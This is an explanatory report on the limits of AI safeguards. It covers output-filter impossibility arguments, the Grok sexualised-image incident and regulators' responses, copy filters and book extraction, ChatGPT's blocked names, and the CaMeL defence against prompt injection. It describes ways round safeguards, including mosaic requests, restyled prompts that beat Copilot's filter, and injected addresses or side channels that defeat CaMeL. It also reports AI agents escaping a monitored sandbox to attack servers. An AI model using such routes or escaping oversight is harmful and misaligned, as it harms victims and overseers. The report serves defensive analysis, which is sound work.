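Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does apply to short outputs. If a harmful text stays harmful after encryption, at least when the reader has the key, a filter can't verify that any output is safe without information about which codes the user has. For any permitted sentence and any forbidden one, some code turns the first into the second. A consistent filter would therefore have to block everything or nothing.

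This argument overstates the risk, because a code that turns "good morning" into a particular recipe must already contain the recipe, so its owner learns nothing from the chatbot. General-purpose codes are the real risk, but the user normally has to tell the model to apply one. A filter that checks the request along with the answer may detect that instruction, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

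### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even a filter that classified every answer correctly could fail, because a user can combine permitted answers into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic. Their example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Each function in the program can be harmless by itself, so a user could request the functions in separate conversations, where the filter would correctly permit each one, and then combine them.

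Counting an account's flags doesn't help here because none of the requests raises a flag. The thief who made twenty payments of £499 avoided flags in the same way. His bank can add up the payments and limit the daily total, but nobody has a comparable way to add up the meanings of twenty conversations.

A mosaic only works if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, any chatbot will supply the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows a dangerous text can arrange the letters to reproduce it. Mosaics are therefore most useful to people who already have much of the expertise. A mosaic can also take many questions. In theory, a model restricted to "yes" and "no" could reveal a text one bit at a time, but at eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions, and the input filter would have to let every one through.

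### Why proofs about particular programs remain possible

Rice's theorem does not rule out formal verification, as Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. The theorem shows that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Engineers usually need to know whether one particular program is safe, and they can write that program in a way that makes a proof easy.

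For example, suppose a program enforces a daily payment limit of £500 by keeping a running total that starts at £0 each morning. It approves a payment only if the new total would be £500 or less, and then updates the total. To prove that the total never exceeds £500, an engineer checks that it starts within the limit and that, if it is within the limit before a payment, it is still within the limit afterwards. The second condition holds because the program refuses any payment that would exceed the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of payments, in any order. Testing could not establish this, because no tester could try every sequence of payments.

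An invariant is a property that holds at the start and remains true after every step. Programmers have used invariants to prove important properties of much larger programs, and researchers have proved some properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance. The method doesn't always succeed, because some safe programs have no proof within a given system of mathematics. Kang and Kim therefore advise engineers to design a program and its proof together, instead of looking for a proof afterward.

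A related approach is to check what a program does while it runs. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions perfectly, even when no filter could predict from the code whether the program would attempt one. To do this, the monitor must see every action and be able to stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment through a route that the monitor didn't cover and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

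Engineers still can't prove that a particular chatbot is safe, but the obstacle is the missing formal definition of a harmful answer, not undecidability.

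## Grok's image tools: restrictions added after the harm

Most of the failures described so far happened in tests, where researchers broke a filter and told its maker. In the winter of 2025–26, however, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted in public threads. Grok's developer, xAI, belongs to the same corporate group as X, so one group controlled the model, its safeguards and the site where the pictures appeared.

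### How the tool reached the public

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under Canadian privacy law, describes how xAI expanded Grok's image tools. In March 2025, xAI began letting people ask the @Grok account on X for pictures, and about a month later it let them ask for edits to existing ones. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model better at preserving the face in a photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an edit button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

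By then people could reach Grok through the @Grok account's public replies, a private chat inside X, or a separate app and website, which the edit button also led to. The later restrictions covered only some of these routes.

Tools for making such pictures already existed but took more work to use. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) list four steps these tools required: find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it somewhere. With @Grok, users needed only a single public reply.

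The companies told the Canadian regulator that they had begun investigating on 28 December, and that users had bypassed the safeguards with harmless-sounding words. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in swimwear.

### Estimates of the scale

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that, by The New York Times's count, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million through two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether those images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

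The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images. The centre's figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing.

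The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Each sampled image represents about 230 on X, so the centre estimated more than 23,000 in all. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly.

A third estimate comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed the account's output for 24 hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. Nine days at that pace would produce 1.4 million, which is close to the newspaper's figure. All three estimates are based on what the pictures show. They don't measure the number of victims, because they can't establish how many of the people pictured were real or had consented.

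### What X restricted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users can have images made | @Grok account | Plain rule |
| 14 January | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | @Grok account | Judgement of content, probably learned |
| 14 January | No such images in countries where they are illegal | X | Plain rule about location, plus a judgement of content |
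| By 19 March | Only paying users can use Grok Imagine | App and website | Plain rule |

A payment check only looks up whether the account has a subscription. The first restriction of 14 January requires the system to decide whether a picture shows a real person and whether the clothing is revealing. Nobody knows how to write that decision as a rule about pixels. X called the change "technological measures" in a statement quoted by DW, without explaining how they worked. They probably involve a learned filter, further training of the model, or both.

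The country block combines a hand-written rule with an output filter. Code can look up where a user appears to be, but the filter still has to recognise the forbidden picture.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that critics immediately called the payment limit insulting and ineffective. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argues that the limit turned the feature into a source of income without dealing with the risk.

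### What testers found afterwards

Conger and colleagues found that after the 14 January block, Grok's public account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover the app or the website.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could avoid the restrictions by going to Grok's website. But Grok refused the one request that her newsroom, Euronews, tried on 20 January.

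Reuters ran the most careful test of Grok, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few cases, the drop could be due to chance.

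The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all of which refused every time. Grok's failure is therefore weak evidence of the limits of learned safeguards. The attackers in earlier cases needed skill, automated searches or thousands of attempts, whereas these reporters described the abuse openly and Grok usually complied. Neglect may partly explain this. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

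To measure what the restrictions still let through in public, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. Some 50,000 of these contained an image Grok had made. An AI model flagged 2,643 of those as containing sexualised images of real people that users had requested without the person's consent. After adding human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. Many users made a picture more revealing through small edits, so the researchers recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation.

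In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated pictures still on Grok's platform.

### Which kind of restriction reduced the harm

The flood of images on X's public threads subsided, and the payment limit is more likely than the content restrictions to have contributed. Conger and colleagues write that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. The share was close to 10% in the nonprofit's sample from 13 and 14 January, which the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites. X announced its content restrictions only on 14 January, so most of that fall came before them.

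But a payment limit should mainly reduce the number of pictures. It lowers the share that is sexualised only if subscribers ask for different things than non-paying users do, perhaps because a payment card makes them easier to identify. That week, the craze may also have been fading, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and xAI may have adjusted its safeguards without announcing it.

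The 3% from February and March can't separate the effects of the two kinds of restriction either, because both were in force by then. It also isn't directly comparable with the January figures. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations that produced non-consensual pictures of real people, while the January studies counted all sexualised images or all images showing minimal clothing. The published evidence doesn't show which kind of restriction reduced the harm, or by how much. X could answer much of the question by publishing daily counts for paying and non-paying users before and after each change.

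The evidence shows more clearly where the restrictions failed. Even a reliable rule has no effect on the website if it covers only the public account, and someone can still make a picture in private, download it and pass it around a school or an office.

### Removing the feature

X never took its most drastic option, which was to disable editing of photographs of people through every access route until it had working safeguards. A system without the feature doesn't have to assess individual pictures, and outsiders can easily check that the feature is gone by requesting an edit.

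A shutdown also blocks harmless edits, and how many it blocks for each harmful one depends on how much of the use is harmful. If 41% to 65% of images in early January were sexualised, a shutdown would have blocked about 0.5 to 1.5 other images for each sexualised one. At the 3% rate of February and March, it would have blocked about 32 other conversations for each abusive one. The first rate counts images and the second counts conversations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a temporary shutdown in the first week of January would have blocked few harmless edits relative to the harm it prevented. A permanent shutdown would be harder to justify if a filter can catch most of the remaining abuse.

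A narrower rule could have let users edit only pictures they had uploaded themselves. This would have slowed abuse but not prevented it, because someone could still save a stranger's photograph and upload it.

Even a small obstacle may matter, though. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, although videos and single images aren't directly comparable. Determined people already had tools before Grok, so much of the increase probably came from people who would not have looked for them.

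### Regulators up to December 2026

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada ruled on 11 June that the companies had used people's personal information without valid consent. The companies disagreed, arguing that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. By then the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but the commissioner concluded that they had not shown that these worked and left the case unresolved. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images from the separate app and website. The commissioner wants stronger powers to force xAI to comply, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

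Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case on X on 12 January and can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, states that the case is still open and now focuses on illegal content. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by then. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the law does not cover that. X's January restrictions had much the same gap.

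The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote. EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

An EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December. Companies may not put an image generator on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against this use, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing photographs. Enforcement depends on national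 authorities, and 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

### Filters that the user can delete

xAI can change Grok for everyone at once, because the model runs on computers the company controls. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control.

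The filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion is the standard example of one that users can remove. Stability AI released both for anyone to download in August 2022. The filter turned each finished picture into a list of numbers, compared it with stored lists that represented sexual content, and replaced the picture with a black image if any were too close a match. It ran on the user's own computer as a separate step in a program the user could edit, so users could switch it off without a jailbreak.

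Neither a better filter nor a hand-written one would have helped, because a ten-line rule with a mathematical proof behind it is as easy to delete as a neural network. Every safeguard in the earlier cases depended on the attacker being unable to delete it.

Downloadable models remained easy to find in 2025. Fontana and colleagues report that Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell examined Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-hosting site, and found many models that could produce pictures of people without their consent. Nobody knows how many pictures people make with them, because no company sees the requests.

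The sites can apply a plain rule and refuse to host such models. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, and 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography in a headline listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But a ban doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers can also act before release by training a model to be less able to produce explicit images. Fontana and colleagues cite one such method, SafeGen, from 2024. With this approach there is no separate filter to switch off, but someone with the weights and suitable pictures can train the model further and may restore what the developer removed.

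## Exact text rules: copying filters and blocked names

Comparing two pieces of text is much easier than judging a picture, and for some harms that may seem to be all a filter needs to do. Language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data, which can expose private details or infringe copyright. A short program can check outputs against the training data and stop exact copies.

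### A filter that stops exact copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter, called MemFree, to test how much protection it would give. A program first indexes runs of ten consecutive tokens from the training data. Whenever the model proposes a token, the filter joins it to the nine tokens before it and looks up that run in the index. If the run is there, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to use another.

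Suppose the index contains the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." and each word or punctuation mark is one token. If the model has written the nine words and would next write a full stop, the filter blocks it. The model then uses its next choice, perhaps an exclamation mark.

The guarantee follows the same argument as the proof about the daily payment limit. An empty answer contains no stored run, and the filter blocks any token that would complete one. So no answer can contain a stored run, whatever its length or the prompt.

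The team tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. The largest model, with 6 billion weights, reproduced more than 12,000 of the test passages exactly without the filter and only 4 with it. Each of those 4 appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. The team had left such rare text out of the index because models mostly memorise text that recurs.

### Storing the index in a Bloom filter

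The training data took up about 800 gigabytes, far too much to search at every token, so the team stored the index in a Bloom filter, which can check whether an item is in a set without storing the item. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Formulas called hash functions turn each item into a few positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To look up an item, the program works out its positions again and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other items may have set the same bits.

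Suppose a filter uses a row of ten bits and two hash functions. One stored passage sets bits 2 and 7, and another sets bits 4 and 9. A new phrase that hashes to bits 3 and 7 passes, because bit 3 is still 0. A new phrase that hashes to bits 4 and 7 is blocked even though it was never stored, because one passage set bit 4 and the other set bit 7. Four of the ten bits are 1, so a random new phrase has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of a false match. With four bits set in a row of 100, the chance would be 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. A stored passage never gets through, because nothing turns its bits back to 0.

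For a false positive rate of f, a well-designed Bloom filter needs about

ln(1/f) / (ln 2)²

bits per item, however long the items are. Ippolito and colleagues used a rate of about 1%, which takes 9.6 bits. Their 1.6-gigabyte filter therefore had room for roughly 1.3 billion runs of ten tokens. One processor core could make 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

At a false-match rate of 1% per token, an answer of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of at least one false match. This does little damage, because the model uses a different word. Correct matches can cause more trouble. In a standard set of summaries of US bills, 3% of the ten-token runs were in the filter. These runs included the titles of statutes, which a summary can't reword.

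### Near-copies

MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the training data on average, but some were still close copies that any reader would recognise. The model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and". This can happen without any intention to evade the filter. When the filter blocks the most likely token, the next most likely is often a trivial variant, and the surrounding text then leads the model back to the memorised passage. Changing every tenth token is enough to satisfy the rule and leaves 90% of the passage intact.

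Near-copies can also be more likely than exact ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave the open model Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3% chance of continuing in exactly Fitzgerald's words, and chances of 14.8% and 6.7% of producing two slightly different versions. A filter that blocked only the exact passage would therefore have missed most of the risk. For another open model, OLMo 2 32B, counting near-copies raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

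Programmers can't solve this by adding every near-copy to the index. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has about 1.25 trillion variants that differ from it in one or two tokens. A rule can instead count the edits between an output and the original, and block the output if the count is below a limit. But someone has to choose the limit, and a good paraphrase may be more edits away from the original than a harmless sentence that shares its stock phrases. Ippolito and colleagues tried a similarity score and warned that it could both overcount and undercount memorised text.

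### The duplicate filter in Copilot

The code-hosting site GitHub uses an exact text rule in its programming assistant, Copilot. In June 2022 it introduced an option to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022).

Ippolito and colleagues turned the option on and gave Copilot the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot correctly stopped, but when they changed the style of the prompt, it produced the whole function in the new style. They needed only ordinary access and no automated search. Copilot also produced some near-copies from unaltered prompts, with small errors or different capitalization.

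GitHub Copilot compares about 150 characters of code with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, according to the company's current documentation. Matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, so an exact copy can pass the filter if the original isn't in a public GitHub repository. According to GitHub's guide to finding matches, some Copilot products don't support blocking and instead give the user references to the matching code. A programmer can then check the original's licence without losing the suggestion.

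### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using the paid interfaces open to any developer. They supplied only a short opening from each book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

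| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of extraction | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

The costs exclude the jailbreak attempts, which were cheap. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the companies. All four models are now old. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and every model failed to continue it.

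Gemini's guard against reciting copyrighted text sometimes cut off answers, but the researchers found ways to reduce the interruptions. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. We can't tell from the study which of the systems, if any, compared outputs with an index of books. A passage that matches thousands of words almost exactly probably contains many ten-token runs that MemFree would have caught, so these results are better evidence of weak or missing checks than of the limits of exact matching.

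In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers gave leading models extra training in expanding plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced substantial verbatim portions of copyrighted books that were not in the extra training data. The researchers doubt that better output filters would solve the problem. Their doubt seems reasonable for near-copies but too pessimistic for verbatim portions, which an exact rule can catch if the book is in its index.

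### Whether near-copies count in court

Copyright infringement doesn't normally require an identical copy, and a German court applied this to a chatbot in November 2025, when the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songwriters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers as reproductions. GEMA, the music rights society that sued, argued that simple questions had produced the lyrics largely word for word (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the original elements remained recognisable in the output, and the court held OpenAI responsible instead of its users. If recognisability is the test, a filter that stops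 only exact copies isn't enough. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists an appeal as pending.

US courts have not settled the question. Sookman (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed claims about infringing outputs to proceed, though the claims could still fail.

The lawsuit over Copilot involved a narrower law against removing details such as the author's name and the licence from a copyrighted work. The trial judge held in 2024 that this law covers only identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). If so, a filter against exact copies would also protect the company from this kind of claim. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in September for a different reason. Writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) held that Copilot creates new works that never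 contained those details, so it doesn't remove them. That decision concerns missing attribution and leaves open whether a near-copy infringes copyright.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late 2024, users discovered that typing the name "David Mayer" anywhere in a ChatGPT conversation produced an error message and ended the chat, 404 Media reported. The same happened when a user spelled the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. That prompt did not contain the name in its normal form, so the rule must have checked the model's output too.

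OpenAI didn't publish the rule, but outsiders could learn a lot about it by trying different names. IFLScience found that ChatGPT could repeat "David Meyer", but it failed on Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the consumer apps, not the interface OpenAI sells to developers. These findings are consistent with a simple text-matching rule added to the apps.

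The likely purpose was to stop ChatGPT from making false statements about real people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower, as TechSpot explains. About a month after the threat, a reader had already noticed that his name broke ChatGPT, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

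The rule also prevented ChatGPT from correctly naming Hood as the whistleblower. But it would have allowed a false story that identified him only by his office, because a text rule checks for exact wording regardless of what the text means.

Most conversations that contain a common name are not about the person who complained. An article in the AI Incident Database gives the example of a teacher who could not get ChatGPT to sort a class list because one student was called David Mayer. It also describes how a website could add a blocked name to its text to stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

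OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but the other five names still caused errors. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported on 4 December that the company would not explain why. If the rule was a list, the repair was simple, because deleting one name does not affect the others.

### When the wording is the harm

An exact rule is much more useful when the harm depends on particular characters. Suppose a company's chatbot can read internal files, and one of them contains a random 16-character password. A paraphrase of the password would be no use to a thief. The company can compare every answer with a list of its passwords and block any match. This will produce almost no false positives, because harmless text is very unlikely to contain the same 16 characters by chance.

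The filter should withhold the whole answer instead of replacing one token as MemFree does, because a password with one wrong character may be easy to repair. If a 16-character password uses only letters and digits, a thief has 16 positions to check and 61 other characters to try in each, which takes at most 976 guesses.

For credit card numbers, the rule also has to allow for spaces and dashes, which a programmer can handle by removing everything except the digits before comparing. Such rules work well against accidental leaks but are weaker when someone can ask the model to disguise the secret, since no filter can cover every code. The company can avoid that problem by keeping passwords out of the files the chatbot can open. This limits the chatbot's actions and doesn't depend on recognising the password in an answer.

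## CaMeL: hand-written code that limits what an AI agent can do

Developers can also use ordinary code to limit what an agent does. The code checks each action before it happens, whatever text led to that action. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

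### Commands and data

An agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow instructions that the stranger has put in the message. This attack is called prompt injection, and if the agent has tools, it can cause the agent to send files or move money.

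Databases once had a similar problem. Websites send them commands in a language called SQL, and many early sites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into the command. SQL uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text, so a customer called O'Brien could break the command by accident, and an attacker could add his own command. Programmers largely solved this problem, known as SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with a blank, such as "find the orders of customer ___", and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

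Language models have no equivalent, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. Florian Tramèr, one of CaMeL's creators, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at telling instructions from data but are still very far from reliable.

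David C therefore advises developers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit its actions with safeguards that contain no language model. He likes the rule that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an assistant from accessing the user's files while it reads a stranger's email. CaMeL allows more by using separate models for reading and planning.

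### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. The second model, the reader, extracts details such as a name or a date from those contents, but it has no tools. (The paper calls them the privileged and the quarantined model.)

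The third part is an interpreter, ordinary code that runs the planner's program and calls the tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before a tool runs, the interpreter passes the tool's inputs and their labels to a policy, a Python function that somebody wrote in advance. The policy returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.

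Suppose a user asks the agent to send the budget to the address in Bob's last email. The planner might write:

```
message = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Where does Bob want the file?", message)
budget  = open_file("budget")
send_file(budget, to=address)
```

The interpreter then works through the program:

1. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
2. It gives the email to the reader, which returns an address. The interpreter checks that the answer has the form of an email address and labels it as coming from the email.
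3. It opens the budget, which only the finance team may read.
4. Before sending, it runs the policy for `send_file`. Suppose this policy allows a file to go to anyone who is in the user's contacts and may read the file, and requires the user's approval for anyone else.

If Bob works in finance and gives his usual address, the system sends the file. If an attacker adds an instruction to the email to forward the whole mailbox, the system doesn't forward it, because the model that reads the email has no tools and the program contains no such step.

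An attacker might instead get the reader to return the attacker's address. The program would then run as the planner wrote it, but with the wrong recipient. Simon Willison, a programmer who proposed the two-model design in 2023, acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) that his original version had this flaw. CaMeL's policy prevents this because the attacker's address isn't in the contacts.

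The policy would also hold up the file if Bob had really changed his address. It checks labels and lists, so it can't tell Bob's new address from an attacker's, and the user has to decide. Anyone who reads the policy can predict this false positive.

The planner's program is like the fixed command in a parameterised query, and the email can only supply a value. A wrong value is more dangerous here than in a database query, where it usually just finds the wrong record. A wrong address could send a confidential file to a thief, so CaMeL needs policies as well as this separation.

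### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a program, and the agent can take only the steps in it. Outside text may affect which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write. CaMeL also guarantees that every tool call satisfies its policy. If the interpreter works correctly, both guarantees hold however persuasive the outside text is.

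Neither promise ensures that the content is true. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews and some of them are fake, the summary may mislead her. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two injections that succeeded in the CaMeL paper's tests, both of which involved false content. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including planted text, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. In the other, the user told the agent to pay a bill according to a file that the attacker had changed. A policy could refuse every payment whose details come from a file, but it would also refuse honest bills.

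An attacker can also gain control through the plan itself. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on a banking task in which the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies switched off, the planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the reader found. The program ran exactly as written, but the attacker's text again determined what the agent did.

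The people who write CaMeL's policies can make mistakes. For example, if an agent may add contacts that it finds in emails, a policy that trusts every contact gives very little protection. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody audits centrally. They recommend writing the rules in a dedicated policy language such as Rego, which makes them easier to test and reuse.

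When a policy doesn't allow an action, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. Willison worries that users will tire of constant requests and say yes to everything, and he points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged. If the attacker's address looks like Bob's and the user clicks "approve", CaMeL sends the file to the attacker.

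The interpreter may have faults as well. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes lost track of a value's origin. They also found that a secret could leak through what a program didn't do, or through whether a policy had blocked the program. One such leak reveals only one bit, but CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could collect a secret bit by bit. Debenedetti and colleagues had not proved their interpreter sound and named a formal treatment as important future work.

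Finally, CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, so it does not protect against a user who wants the agent to do harm or, as Tallam and Miller note, a user who has been tricked into giving the agent a malicious request.

### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that researchers used to test other defences against prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks set in an office, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, a figure that Tallam and Miller repeat. The revised version, from June 2025, reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

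Other teams have since measured a much larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the test and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result, completed 59. The comparison may favour the newer system, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their set-up.

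Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without its policies, which shows the downside of the policies. They used GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori is their own agent.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, policies on | 67 of 96 (70%) | 2 of 864 |

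Most of CaMeL's protection in this test came from separating the planner from the reader. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, a plan to summarise recent transactions would not include a payment. The policies stopped the remaining attacks, fewer than 1% of the total, but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The test may understate the policies' value because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew that the policies were off could concentrate on changing the payee in a payment that the plan already includes.

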